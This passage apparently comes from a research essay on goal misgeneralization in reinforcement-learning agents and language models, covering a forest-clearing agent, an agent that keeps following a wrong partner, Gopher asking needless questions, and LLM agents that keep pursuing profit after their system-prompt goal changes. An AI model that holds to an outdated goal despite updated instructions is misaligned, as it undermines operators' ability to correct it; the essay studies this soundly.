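As with keys, the choice tests cannot distinguish an outdated value from a goal of having shields. Experimenters could partly check which it is by running the critic on the same grid with and without one shield in the inventory, and taking the difference between the two predictions as its estimate of that shield's value. They could repeat this with five, three, one and no monsters.

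A correct estimate of a shield's value falls to zero when no monsters remain. The 25-step agents probably saw the number of monsters fall during training, even if it seldom reached zero, so their critic may have learned part of this relationship. If the critic's estimate drops to about zero once the monsters are gone but the agent keeps collecting shields, that estimate cannot explain the collecting. If it stays high, an outdated estimate could be the cause, but confirming this would require editing a similar quantity in the actor.

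## Two agents that are told their behaviour no longer pays

Two of the agents that Shah and colleagues studied receive evidence that their behaviour is failing. One clears a forest and then earns almost no reward, and the other keeps losing points by following its partner. The shield collectors in Monster Gridworld, by contrast, receive no signal that shields have become useless and only collect fewer apples than they could.

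The forest agent never stops training, so poor results gradually change its weights. The partner-following agent has frozen weights, but it has a memory and receives its latest reward as an input. If training has taught it to respond to penalties by changing its behaviour, it could do so within an episode, even after a single penalty.

A satnav can improve in both ways, by getting new maps from its maker or by recalculating the route when the driver misses a turn. Recalculating uses an ability the satnav already has, while new maps turn it into a slightly different device. Similarly, correction within an episode is part of the policy we want to explain, whereas a weight change replaces that policy with another.

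### A forest that stops growing back

Tree Gridworld is a 10 × 10 grid that starts with ten trees. The agent sees the whole grid and earns 1 point for each tree it chops, which removes the tree. Whenever there are fewer than ten trees, a new one appears on a random empty square with this probability:

r = max(r_min, r_max × log(1 + n) / log(1 + n_max))

Here n is the current number of trees and n_max is 10. Shah and colleagues set r_max to 0.3 and r_min to one in a million. Trees therefore grow back more slowly as they become scarce, and almost never once they are gone:

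| Trees left | Chance of a new tree per step | Average wait for a new tree |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.288 | 3.5 steps |
| 5 | 0.224 | 4.5 steps |
| 3 | 0.173 | 5.8 steps |
| 1 | 0.087 | 11.5 steps |
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 steps |

In the long run, the agent cannot chop more trees than grow. If it keeps about nine standing, it can earn roughly 0.29 points per step, compared with 0.09 if it keeps only one. Chopping the last tree earns one more point, but after that the agent earns almost nothing.

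The researchers ran 256 copies of the grid at once, all with the same policy, and never reset them. There was no separate test phase. At any moment, the agent's training was everything it had experienced so far.

To measure how eagerly the agent chopped trees, they took its policy at various points and ran it for 200 steps on a grid with n trees, where a new tree immediately replaced each one it chopped. They defined its affinity for trees as

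a = (R_agent − R_random) / (R_greedy − R_random)

where each R is the total reward of a policy over the 200 steps. The random policy moves at random, and the greedy policy always goes for trees. If the random policy chopped 5 trees, the greedy policy 45 and the agent 25, for example, the agent's affinity would be 0.5. The researchers ran this test 100 times for each number of trees from 1 to 10.

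At first the agent moved randomly and rarely chopped anything, so the grids usually held ten trees. As it learned to chop, its reward rose and the number of trees fell. It still clearly favoured trees when only one to three were left, and it chopped down every tree in most of the grids. Its reward then stayed near zero for a long time.

Eventually its affinity fell to about zero on grids with one to three trees, and both the trees and the reward recovered. By the end, it left trees alone when there were six or fewer and chopped much more eagerly when there were seven or more. The grids then usually held six to nine trees. These details come from one randomly chosen run, but Shah and colleagues saw the same pattern with other random seeds. When they set r_min to zero, the agent cleared the trees and never recovered.

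### Why the recovery fits several explanations

An agent with an outdated value would be expected to correct its behaviour slowly, through experience. While trees were plentiful, the agent learned that they were worth chopping. Once trees are scarce, each disappointing result removes only a fraction of the error under the value-update rule, so the agent keeps chopping until enough bad results have accumulated.

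However, the recovery may take so long because the agent has little evidence to learn from. On a bare grid it gets no reward whatever it does, and once it predicts this correctly, it has no prediction error to learn from. To learn to spare scarce trees, it has to encounter some. If all 256 grids are bare, a tree appears on one of them about every 3,900 steps. If the agent leaves that tree alone, the grid will have seven trees after another 38 steps on average. If the agent chops it at once, it gets one point and the grid is bare again. The agent might therefore learn quickly from each useful experience but have few of them during a long period without reward.

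Gradually replacing a habit would look similar to gradually replacing a goal, because continued training weakens whichever one makes the agent chop scarce trees. Either way, affinity falls and the trees recover.

It is also unclear whether the agent's estimate was ever outdated in the strict sense of having been correct and later becoming wrong. While the agent moved randomly, it seldom saw a grid with few trees, so it had little chance to form a correct estimate for that case. It probably applied what it had learned about plentiful trees to scarce ones. That would be an error of generalization from the start, like the CoinRun critic's response to a bare end wall.

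The goal explanation has a different problem. Shah and colleagues describe the misgeneralized goal as chopping trees as fast as possible. They argue that until the reward peaked, the agent was so unskilled that getting better at chopping always increased its reward, so its experience fit both this goal and sustainable chopping. But each chop earns one point, so chopping as many trees as possible over the long run is exactly what the designers rewarded. An agent with that goal would clear the grid only if it didn't know that new trees depend on old ones. Once it learned this, it would spare scarce trees without changing its goal.

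A misgeneralized goal would therefore have to be short-sighted, such as chopping the next tree as soon as possible whatever happens afterwards. The published results do not show whether the agent had such a goal or predicted the regrowth badly.

### Measuring the recovery more finely

Experimenters could plant a tree on every bare grid once every hundred steps and count how many scarce trees the agent meets before it learns to spare them. If the agent recovers much sooner than it did in the original run, the long delay in that run was mainly due to a lack of evidence.

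They could also save frozen copies of the network throughout the recovery and test each one on unfamiliar arrangements, such as a single tree in a corner or behind a barrier. If training is correcting separate responses, the agent should start sparing scarce trees in one kind of arrangement after another. If training is correcting a shared estimate or goal, this change should appear in all arrangements at about the same time.

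The affinity results offer a rough version of this test. The agent first learned to spare trees when there were one to three, and only later when there were up to six. This looks like a correction spreading from one situation to the next, but we would expect the same order under any of the explanations, because sparing trees brings less reward on fuller grids. Going from one tree to three doubles the rate of regrowth, while going from five to seven raises it by only 16 percent.

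To tell an outdated value from a short-sighted goal, experimenters would again need to find a prediction of reward inside the actor. If the prediction fell during the recovery, and raising it to its old level made the agent clear the grid again, the prediction would be controlling the behaviour.

### How the partner-following agent learned to follow

The other agent comes from *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2022), a project on agents that learn from others while they act. A later version appeared in 2023 as *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*.

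The agent moves through a hilly 3D world with obstacles and large coloured spheres. Each episode has a hidden order in which the agent should keep visiting the spheres, and the reverse order earns the same reward. The agent always gains 1 point for the first sphere it enters. After that, it gains 1 point for each correct sphere and loses 1 point for each wrong one. After a mistake, it continues as if the wrong sphere had been its first. With five spheres, the chance of guessing a correct order is 1 in 12.

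During training, a partner that knew the order appeared and disappeared at random. The agent earned nothing for following the partner, but doing so was the easiest way to find the order. Because the partner was sometimes absent, the agent also had to remember what it had seen. Agents trained without a partner learned to avoid the spheres altogether.

The team also trained the network to predict the partner's position. Without this extra task, agents treated the partner as part of the background and scored nothing. The task therefore trained the network to track its partner directly, not only through the reward.

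The finished agent does more than repeat a fixed route. In 1,000 trials, the partner demonstrated one of the two correct orders, and whenever the agent completed a correct cycle, it went in the same direction as the partner. According to *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, the agent could also follow and remember the order when up to 30 percent noise disturbed the partner's movements, although its training had included no such noise. So it seems to learn where the partner is going, not just copy each movement.

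### A partner that is always wrong

In their test, Shah and colleagues used worlds with five spheres and kept the partner present for the whole episode. They paired the agent with an expert, a partner that acted randomly, or an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. They ran each pairing with 100 random seeds.

The agent kept following the anti-expert and scored far below a random policy. The test worlds were larger than the training worlds, but this cannot explain the low score, because Shah and colleagues report on their video page that the agent did about as well as the expert when the two were paired.

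The penalties gave the agent plenty of evidence. In a flat world of the same size, a bot that follows the correct order scores about 23.5 points. An agent that followed an anti-expert at that pace would gain 1 point at the first sphere and then lose 1 at each of the next 22 or so. It could have scored 0 by staying away from the spheres.

This comes closer to a devaluation test than any of the earlier experiments, because the agent can observe that its behaviour no longer pays.

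The test still differs from the standard devaluation procedure in two ways. First, points are worth as much as before, but following the partner no longer earns them, which makes the test more like one where an action stops producing its outcome. Second, the agent receives penalties while it acts, whereas a devaluation test withholds feedback so that the rat must combine two facts it learned separately. If the agent had stopped following, it might only have been using a learned rule such as "after a penalty, leave the partner".

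In a version closer to the original, the agent could first go from the blue sphere to the red one alone and lose a point. The partner would then appear and make the same move. An agent that combined the two events would not follow the partner on that step, even though it had not yet been penalised while following it.

The agent's persistence rules out one form of outdated value, in which the agent's memory holds an estimate of what following is worth and each penalty lowers it substantially. That estimate would have collapsed after a few spheres. The agent could still be relying on an estimate stored in its frozen weights, or it could have a habit of following or a goal of copying the partner.

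### Why persistence does not prove habit

The agent may never have needed its reward input while a partner was present. The partners in training were almost perfect, so the agent could find the order by watching them. Bhoopchand and colleagues consider the failure unsurprising for this reason. An unused signal cannot affect behaviour, whether that behaviour is a habit or serves a goal.

The agent might even take the penalties into account and still keep following. Its partner in training was nearly perfect, so almost every penalty must have come from the agent's own mistakes, such as brushing against the wrong sphere, and the best response was to follow the partner more closely. An agent that wanted only points and had learned this would follow an anti-expert even more carefully when penalised. It would have the intended goal but a false belief about its partner.

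*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* provides some evidence from inside the network. It describes a unit in the agent's memory that becomes active whenever the agent enters a sphere. A penalty reduces this activity when the agent is alone, but not when a partner is present. The team suggests that the unit anticipates reward.

If that is right, the network can register a penalty, but the partner's presence stops the penalty from lowering the expected reward. This would fit an outdated value. But the observation comes from a few plotted episodes, and nobody has shown that the unit influences where the agent goes. Experimenters could test this by lowering the unit's activity while an anti-expert is present. If the agent then stopped following its partner but could still navigate, it was probably following because of an expectation of reward.

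Another possibility is that the agent keeps following the anti-expert because it has no better strategy. Shah and colleagues say it should follow the anti-expert at first, notice the penalty, and then explore to find the right order. The final agent may not be able to explore this way, since it failed to solve the task in an episode without a partner.

The agent lacked this skill partly because of how the team trained it. In a small, empty world with four spheres, agents first learned to follow the partner, then to remember the order, and finally to work out the order alone by testing different spheres. The team wanted to keep the final agent from reaching this last stage, so they adjusted the difficulty of the tasks during training so that learning from a partner was always more useful than working alone.

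A lack of skill would explain why the agent doesn't find the correct order, but not why it keeps entering spheres when it could avoid them. However, training would almost never have rewarded avoiding spheres while a partner was present, so the agent may not have learned to do that either.

A better test would pair an agent that learned to explore alone with an anti-expert in the same small world. If the agent soon left its partner and found the order by itself, the final agent's persistence would probably be due to missing skills. If it kept following, a lack of skill could not explain why. Nobody appears to have published this test.

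### Varying when the penalties start

The preprint describes one episode in which the partner visited the spheres in the correct order for 900 steps and then in a wrong order, and the agent kept following it. A proper experiment would have the partner go wrong from the start in some episodes and after 5, 10 or 20 correct spheres in others. Experimenters would record how often the agent enters the partner's next sphere after one penalty, two penalties, and so on.

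An agent that tracks its partner's reliability should stop following sooner when the partner has a short record of success. The record should make no difference if the sight of the partner triggers following regardless of reward, or if the agent has a goal of copying the partner. This test can therefore show whether the agent uses the partner's record, but it cannot distinguish a habit from a goal.

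Because the reward is an input to the network, experimenters can also change it without changing anything else. They could show the agent +1 each time it follows an anti-expert to a wrong sphere, or −1 each time it follows an expert to a correct one. If these false signals didn't change its behaviour, the agent would be ignoring its rewards when a partner is present. If false penalties made it follow an expert more closely, it would be treating penalties as signs of its own mistakes.

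### Removing the partner midway

In another episode, the partner showed the agent a wrong order and then disappeared. Bhoopchand and colleagues found that the agent then repeated the wrong path alone. Because the partner was no longer visible, the agent could not simply have been responding to it and must have stored something about the demonstration.

The agent could have stored a path through the world or the order of the spheres. To find out which, Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest moving the spheres at the moment the partner disappears while keeping their order. If the agent stored a path, it should go to the old locations. If it instead visits the spheres in the demonstrated order at their new locations, it is adapting its route to reproduce an outcome, which would be evidence of a goal.

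Experimenters should also check whether penalties change what the agent does once it is alone. If it abandons the wrong order after a few penalties, it can learn from its rewards when there is no partner to follow. The experimenters could then bring the anti-expert back. An agent that returned to the wrong order would be following its partner despite what it had just learned from its own rewards.

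### Training with partners of mixed reliability

Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training the agent with a wider range of partners, including some with different objectives, so that it learns when to copy and when to explore. Even a few bad partners could matter. Suppose 1 percent of training partners always choose the wrong sphere, and an agent with a good partner gets a penalty at one sphere in ten through its own mistakes. The odds that a new partner is bad start at 1 to 99. A penalty is ten times as likely with a bad partner, so each penalty multiplies the odds by ten, and two in a row make them about even.

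| Penalties in a row | Probability that the partner is bad |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 91% |

If training never included a bad partner, the starting probability that a partner is bad is zero, and no number of penalties can raise it. A trained network may not calculate such probabilities exactly, but its training would have given it no reason to suspect its partner.

Success would show that an agent of this design can learn to use its rewards when a partner is present, though the new agent might have learned only a narrow rule, such as leaving any partner that causes a penalty at the second sphere. As with the CoinRun agents trained on moved coins, success would not show why the original agent kept following.

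To check this, experimenters could train the agent with partners that are either right or wrong for a whole episode, then test it with one that is right for ten spheres before it starts going wrong. An agent with the narrow rule would keep following, while one that keeps updating its estimate of the partner's reliability should stop after a few penalties, although the earlier successes might delay it. The partner could then return to the correct order while the agent is still exploring. If the agent started following again after seeing the partner's choices agree with its own rewards, it would be using the partner as a means of earning points.

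## A language model that asks needless questions

The agents discussed so far learned their behaviour through reward. A language model can also learn a behaviour from a few examples in its prompt, the text it receives before it replies, while its weights stay the same. Shah and colleagues used such examples to produce goal misgeneralization without reinforcement learning.

Researchers gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model from 2021, a description of a computer system that evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3. According to the description, an expression could have "zero or more" unknown variables, and the system asks for any unknown values before answering. Ten worked examples followed, each with exactly two unknowns, so the system always asked two questions and then answered.

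Shah and colleagues then tried expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number, and measured how likely Gopher was to continue with a question or an answer. Gopher generally asked for the values it needed when there were one or three unknowns, but it asked needless questions when there were none. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", and when the user replied "6", it answered 8. In other transcripts it asked for the 8 in 9 − 8 and the 2 in −5 + 2.

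The model solved all three of these sums, and it already had every number it needed when it asked. In another transcript, it correctly asked for u in 6 + u, learned that u was −4, and answered −4 instead of 2. It could therefore make either mistake, asking needlessly or miscalculating, without making the other.

### Three ways to arrive at "What's 6?"

Imagine a trainee waiter who has heard a colleague ask ten customers how they would like their steak cooked. The next customer orders soup, and the trainee asks how they would like it cooked. He may be repeating a phrase, he may think the restaurant requires a question with every order, or he may want to talk to the customers.

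Gopher could likewise have copied a pattern from its prompt. It did not copy the examples exactly, or it would have asked two questions every time. But the results fit a looser pattern, in which the first reply to an expression is always a question and later replies depend on what is still unknown.

| Unknowns | Questions needed | Copying the examples exactly | Always opening with a question | Gopher's typical behaviour |
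|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Gopher could also have been trying to do the task correctly, with a false belief about what the task was. In all ten examples, the user supplied numbers before the system answered. A model that gave the examples more weight than the description might conclude that it has to get a number from the user before it calculates, or that "6" is a label whose value could be anything.

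Shah and colleagues describe the misgeneralized goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. If Gopher had this goal in the strict sense, it would try another way to question the user when the usual way was blocked.

An outdated value is a less natural explanation here, because the prompt contains no rewards from which Gopher could have learned the value of asking a question.

### A test for each explanation

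To test for copying, experimenters can vary the number of unknowns in the examples. Suppose a model ignores the expression and estimates the chance of an opening question from the examples alone, using a simple formula such as (k + 1) / (n + 2), where k of the n examples open with a question. If all ten examples do, the estimate is 11/12, or 92 percent. If one of the ten examples instead has no unknowns and goes straight to the answer, the estimate falls only to 10/12, or 83 percent. A model that had misread the task could learn from that one example that a question is sometimes unnecessary, and its needless questions should almost disappear. A sharp drop in needless questions would therefore be evidence against this crude kind of copying, but not against a goal of questioning the user, because the new example might also stop the model from adopting that goal.

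To test whether the model asks questions because it misreads the problem as missing a value, the user could write that 6 + 2 equals 8 and then ask for the value of 6 + 2. The model should then answer if misreading is the only cause, but should still ask a question if it is copying the format or pursuing a goal of questioning the user.

The third test makes the model choose between asking and answering. The description could state that the session ends after the model's first reply, so a model that asks "What's 6?" never gives an answer. If it understands the limit and still asks, it is either copying the examples or pursuing a goal of asking that outweighs answering. To tell which, experimenters could require the model to send its questions through a command that appears in none of the examples. If it used the command for real unknowns but not for 6 + 2, the needless question probably depended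 on the old format. Using the command in both cases would mean the model had adapted how it asks, as pursuing a goal requires.

Shah and colleagues report only the version of the experiment in which every example has two unknowns. Gopher is several generations old, so evidence about current systems has to come from other models.

### A devaluation experiment that nobody has run

Schulz and Scheuber describe how to carry out outcome devaluation on a language-model agent to find out whether compulsive behaviour comes from weak goal-directed control or from excess habit. Two identical copies of the agent would earn rewards for responding to cues, one training briefly and the other at length. The experimenters would make the outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without comment or by telling the agents that it no longer has value. They would then test both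 copies without feedback.

This is only a proposal. Schulz and Scheuber's results are an audit of 43 studies, most of which apply psychiatric terms to machines, and a check on one study of anxiety in GPT-4. In that study, GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read about a traumatic event and fell after it read a relaxation text. Three models from other developers correctly predicted the direction and size of both changes for a human reader, so the scores cannot show whether GPT-4 had an anxiety-like state or was continuing the text as human writing would suggest.

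They also write that a language-model agent can show goal-directed learning. Their evidence is a 2023 study by Binz and Schulz, in which GPT-3's choices in a text-based task showed signs of planning with a model of which actions lead to which outcomes. Such planning would help an agent pass a devaluation test but wouldn't guarantee that it passes.

A language model might also imitate habits described in its training text, since psychology texts describe people and animals that, after long training, keep working for outcomes that have become worthless. Schulz and Scheuber therefore rely most on a test inside the network, which silences the pathway from cue to response. If excess habit causes the persistence, the agent should then start responding to the devaluation. But experimenters first have to find separate habitual and goal-directed parts, which current networks rarely have. In *Generative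 Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026) built an agent with a separate module for each. However, they supplied its habits from a ready-made collection, so silencing the habit module would mostly confirm their design.

Schulz's preprint *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) describes a related reward experiment on twin copies of a small language model. In one version, the first copy receives a reward 90 percent of the time after a certain sequence of answers and 10 percent of the time after any other, so ΔP is 0.8. The second copy receives the same rewards as the first, whatever it answers. This resembles contingency degradation, but the experiment tests whether earlier control over rewards speeds up later learning, not whether a model stops responding once its answers no longer matter.

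### A key with no door to open

In a study by Arghal and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B sometimes collected a key in grids that had no door, which is the closest published parallel to Gopher's needless question. The model knew how to use a key, since it fetched the key and reached the goal every time a door blocked the path.

The instructions explain keys and doors and include an example grid that contains both. The model may have copied the sequence of fetching a key first, misread the grid, or had a general tendency to pursue keys. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games because of its training text. One could test the prompt's influence by removing the explanation and the example from the instructions when the grid has no door. If the model then ignored the key, the prompt would be a likelier cause than a general tendency to pursue keys.

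Their work also offers a way to check whether the model misreads the grid. In grids without keys, they trained a classifier to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. On average, 57.9 percent of the model's wrong moves would have been correct on the reconstructed grid. The reconstructions are imperfect, and some of these matches must be due to chance, since there are only four possible moves. Still, the same method could show whether the model represents a door that isn't there when it goes for a useless key.

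### A target that expires halfway

Other experiments give the agent a target and later make it obsolete. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. In the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the text), they set the goal of minimizing carbon emissions. But the agent was first supposed to maximize profit until the fund met a stated condition, then buy low-emission stocks and sell the others.

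Two scores measured different kinds of failure. The first, for wrong actions, was 0.2 if an agent put 80 percent of its budget into low-emission stocks in a baseline run but only 60 percent after the profit phase. The second measured how many high-emission stocks the agent failed to sell.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero for wrong actions in all 240 runs, even after 64 steps of pursuing profit. GPT-4o mini failed substantially after only 16 steps. All four models did worse after longer profit phases, and they generally failed more by keeping old stocks than by buying the wrong new ones.

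This resembles the effect of extensive training on rats, but the models' weights never changed, and the repetition was only in their input text. To test whether the length of that text caused the failures, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with equally long filler, and most failures became much smaller. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with meaningless sentences, failures increased with the number of such replies. Both results suggest that the models copy patterns from their own past replies, much as Gopher may have copied its examples. However, most correlations between failures in the version with meaningless replies and failures in the original were not statistically significant.

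Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran similar tests on newer models. One test comes closer to devaluation. After an agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, the experimenters changed the goal in its system prompt to minimizing emissions, without announcing the change. GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before acting usually switched. Menon and colleagues could not tell whether the models that persisted had missed the change or had noticed it and continued anyway. Missing the change would be a misreading, while continuing despite noticing it could be a habit or a preference for the old goal.

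### Users who change their minds

Two benchmarks measure how well agents adapt when users change everyday requests. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 165 tasks on simulated websites. By default, the user stepped in 60 percent of the way through to add a requirement, correct a mistake or withdraw a detail. After a correction, Claude Opus 4.5 completed more than half of the tasks within about 15 further actions. Without the correction, most models completed almost none, so success nearly always required the agent to drop its original target. The failures are harder to interpret, because an agent might also have failed if given the correct request from the start.

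Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, found that the rate of fully correct solutions across eight models was significantly lower when the final request emerged from a changing conversation than when the user stated it all at once. In a set of 627 cases, the average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the conversations contained more outdated and withdrawn information.

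They also built a system that lists the current requirements before the model replies, which raised the average score on a general test from 0.367 to 0.467. If a list helps, part of the problem is probably keeping track of what the user wants. A list would be less helpful to an agent strongly attached to its old target.

### What changes when an experimenter can tell the agent

A frozen CoinRun agent cannot learn that coins have become worthless, but a language model can read that they have. An experimenter can therefore devalue an outcome with one sentence, without retraining the model, and undo the change by starting a new conversation.

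A sentence such as "profit no longer matters" is both information and a hint about what to do. An agent that stops pursuing profit after reading it may have worked out that its actions no longer lead to anything valuable, or it may simply be obeying. The students in de Wit and colleagues' shock experiment were also told that the electrodes were disconnected, but they had their own reasons to avoid a shock, so nobody had to ask them to stop pressing the pedal.

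The confound is worse when the original goal also came from the prompt. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) presents evidence that language models maintain a goal by frequently rereading the text of the task. If so, rewriting that text gives the agent a different goal rather than lowering the value of the outcome it was pursuing. A model that switches in Menon and colleagues' test has shown that it reads its current instructions, but we learn little from this about a goal acquired in training. Arike and colleagues limit their claims in the same way, since they studied only goals that came from prompts.

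Menon and colleagues measured obedience separately by putting one goal in the system prompt and the opposite goal in a user message, then recording which one the agent followed. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run and also resisted drift well. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often but drifted easily in other tests, while the Gemini models mostly followed the user yet switched reliably when the system prompt changed. Obedience to the system prompt therefore doesn't explain which models adapt. This evidence is limited, because the test covered only a few models and measured which of two instructions they followed, so even a model that followed the user was obeying an instruction.

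A better experiment would first train an agent by reward, without describing the task's outcomes in words. It might learn that one lever earns blue tokens and another earns red ones, and that a shop accepts both. The agent would then read a notice that the shop no longer takes blue tokens. The notice doesn't mention levers, so the agent would have to combine it with what it had learned in training to change its behaviour. In a separate condition, the user would ask the agent to stop using the lever that earns blue tokens, without giving a reason. An agent that complied with the request but ignored the notice would be obedient, yet insensitive to the value of the outcome.

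Schulz and Scheuber suggest a useful control, an untrained copy that receives the training history in words. If this copy made the same choices after the notice, a description alone could produce them, and the experiment would show little about what reward training had added. Before drawing that conclusion, the experimenters would also have to ask the trained agent which lever earns which token. If it answered correctly but still worked for blue tokens, not knowing the outcome could not explain why it persisted.

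## What formal definitions of goal-directedness say about these cases

Each test described so far suits one game. A formal definition of goal-directedness could apply to any game, because it specifies how to judge from a record of a system's behavior whether a goal explains that behavior. Researchers have proposed several such definitions, and whether these agents count as goal-directed under them depends heavily on which other explanations each definition includes.

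### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) distinguishes two ways of describing a system. A device description gives a rule that turns inputs into actions. An agent description names a goal and predicts that the system will pursue it well. Some systems, such as thermostats, fit both the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room near the chosen temperature", and neither description is much simpler than the other.

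Langosco and colleagues based their formal definition of goal misgeneralization on this distinction. For an observed path τ, they calculate two probabilities:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

The first sum covers all the reward functions R that the system might be pursuing. η(R) is the prior probability of each, and p(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would take the path τ, allowing for some mistakes. The second sum does the same for devices d. Behaviour counts as goal-directed if p_agt is greater than p_dev on average, and as goal misgeneralization if the system also earns little reward in the new environment.

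The definition was tested on four kinds of path through a 20 × 20 grid. Each score is the negative logarithm of one of the two probabilities, so a lower score means a better explanation.

| Path | Agent score | Device score | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the usual goal square, with the goal there | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| To the usual goal square, with the goal elsewhere (goal misgeneralization) | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
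| Random moves from an unfamiliar start (capability failure) | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| To the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The difference of 15.9 means that the misgeneralizing path is about e^15.9, or 8 million, times as probable under the agent descriptions as under the device descriptions.

The devices score only slightly better than the agents on the capability failure. Guessing each of the 50 moves at random from four options would score 50 × ln 4, or about 69.3. The devices predict this path no better than that, and the agents do slightly worse, so the verdict "device" does not show that the system has a habit.

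Langosco and colleagues generated these paths by rule, not with a trained network, and designed the misgeneralizing path to imitate their maze agent. For that path, a program chose a random start and took the shortest route to the square where the goal used to be. The result shows that the definition can detect a direct route to a fixed place, but it is not evidence about why the maze agent or the CoinRun agent behaves as it does.

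### Which habits can compete

As Langosco and colleagues describe the devices in this comparison, each one detects only the type of cell (empty, wall, start or goal) it faces in the direction of its last move. A deterministic rule assigns one of four moves to each type, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible rules. In open space, a device always faces an empty cell, so it makes the same move every time, apart from random mistakes. No device can therefore follow a habit that depends on its position, such as "go up in the last column and right everywhere else".

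A simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose a system starts in an open 20 × 20 grid, facing right, ten columns to the left of the top right corner and ten rows below it. It moves right ten times, reaches the wall, and moves up ten times. With equal prior probabilities for all the rules in a class, and for all squares as goals, the scores are roughly as follows:

| Description of the system | Score |
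|---|---|
| Random moves | 27.7 |
| Device that sees only the type of cell it faces | 26 |
| Device with a separate instruction for every square | 27.7 |
| Agent whose goal is one of the 400 squares | 16 |
| Device that sees the cell it faces and its own last move | 7 |

The agent's score has three parts. Picking out the corner from 400 squares adds ln 400, or about 6. Not knowing in advance how often the system makes mistakes adds ln 21, or about 3. The remaining 7 comes from the first ten moves, when going up would have been as good as going right, so the goal does not predict which one the system will choose.

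The device that sees its last move needs only three instructions: keep going right over open ground, turn up at a wall, and then keep going up. Each adds ln 4, or about 1.4, and the allowance for mistakes again adds 3. The agent description wins easily against devices that see only the cell they face, but the verdict for the same path changes to "device" once the devices can also see their last move.

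The devices in the original work by Orseau and colleagues also take their last move as input. Langosco and colleagues say they follow the same method, so their devices may have done this too, which would give 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, rules. But none of those rules could depend on position either.

A larger set of habits does not always help the devices. A device with a separate instruction for every square could reproduce any fixed route to the corner, but on a single path every square is new, so earlier moves don't help predict the next one. The device has an advantage only over many paths. It can add at most 400 × ln 4, or about 555, before it has an instruction for every square, while the goal adds another 7 for every path like the one above, because it never explains why the system always goes right first. After about 80 such paths, the device would be the better explanation. An agent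 with the goal of reaching the corner and a habit of going right when both ways are equally good would explain the paths better still, but neither class includes that combination.

The example favours habit because the route is simple. In a maze without loops, the shortest route determines every turn, and the three instructions would soon lead into a dead end. A habit could explain the maze agent's success in new mazes only if it also depended on the arrangement of walls.

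Orseau and colleagues consider the extreme case, where every rule that a computer can follow counts as a device and shorter programs are more probable. One such program takes a goal as input and works out how to pursue it. Every agent is then also a device, and describing it as one adds at most the length of this program to the description, however long the path. They conclude that the probability that a system is an agent is subjective, because it depends on the observer's prior assumptions.

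A system that only responds to stimuli can also be classified as an agent. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which can play the board game Go well just by reacting to positions, without looking ahead. Even so, "it wants to win" is a far shorter description of the network than a list of its weights. A CoinRun network could likewise count as an agent even if it had learned only reactions.

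### Which goals can compete

The set of possible goals matters as much as the set of habits. In one of Orseau and colleagues' examples, a system heads towards one balloon and then turns towards another. Devices score 64.5 on this path and agents with a single fixed goal score 92.1, where lower is better, so the system looks like a device. If agents may change goals along the way, their score falls to 30.3, and the system looks like an agent.

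Langosco and colleagues did not allow such changes. This would be a problem for the maze agent trained with cheese in a 5 × 5 region, whose choice between the cheese and the corner depends on the layout. The goals they consider are also limited to reaching a particular square, which excludes collecting keys. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* notes that the mistaken goal is difficult to define even in a game built to study that error.

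The definition has no separate category for outdated values. If an agent goes to a square because it wrongly predicts reward there, the test counts it as having the goal of reaching that square.

### Behaviour consistent with a goal

The definition used by Shah and colleagues needs no prior probabilities. It requires that a model's behaviour be consistent with an unintended goal and that the model be capable of the intended task. They count a model as capable of a task if it can quickly learn to do it well, for example through a better prompt or a little extra training. "Quickly" here is relative to learning the task from scratch.

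The CoinRun agent appears to meet both requirements. It reaches the end of most levels, and a similar agent learned to go back for moved coins after further training on them. The partner-following agent is harder to classify. It follows well, but the intended task includes finding the right order after its partner has gone wrong, and its designers had deliberately kept it from learning to explore alone. If it could not learn this quickly, its behaviour would be a capability failure under the definition. Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional and set no limit on how much extra training is still "quick".

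The definition doesn't require a goal inside the network. Three CoinRun agents could make identical moves on every test level but choose them differently. One follows rules for running and jumping, another uses an outdated prediction of reward, and the third would find a new route if its usual one were blocked. All three reach the end equally well, so all three are consistent with the goal of reaching it. We can therefore use the definition to identify a failure before we know its cause, but not to determine which of the three explanations is right.

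A formal definition of goal-directedness can't always identify a single goal. Shah and colleagues accept that several goals may fit an agent's behaviour at once, as they do on ordinary CoinRun levels. Adding detour levels could reduce the number of goals that fit, but only because those levels produce new behaviour.

### Would the agent act differently if the outcome were guaranteed?

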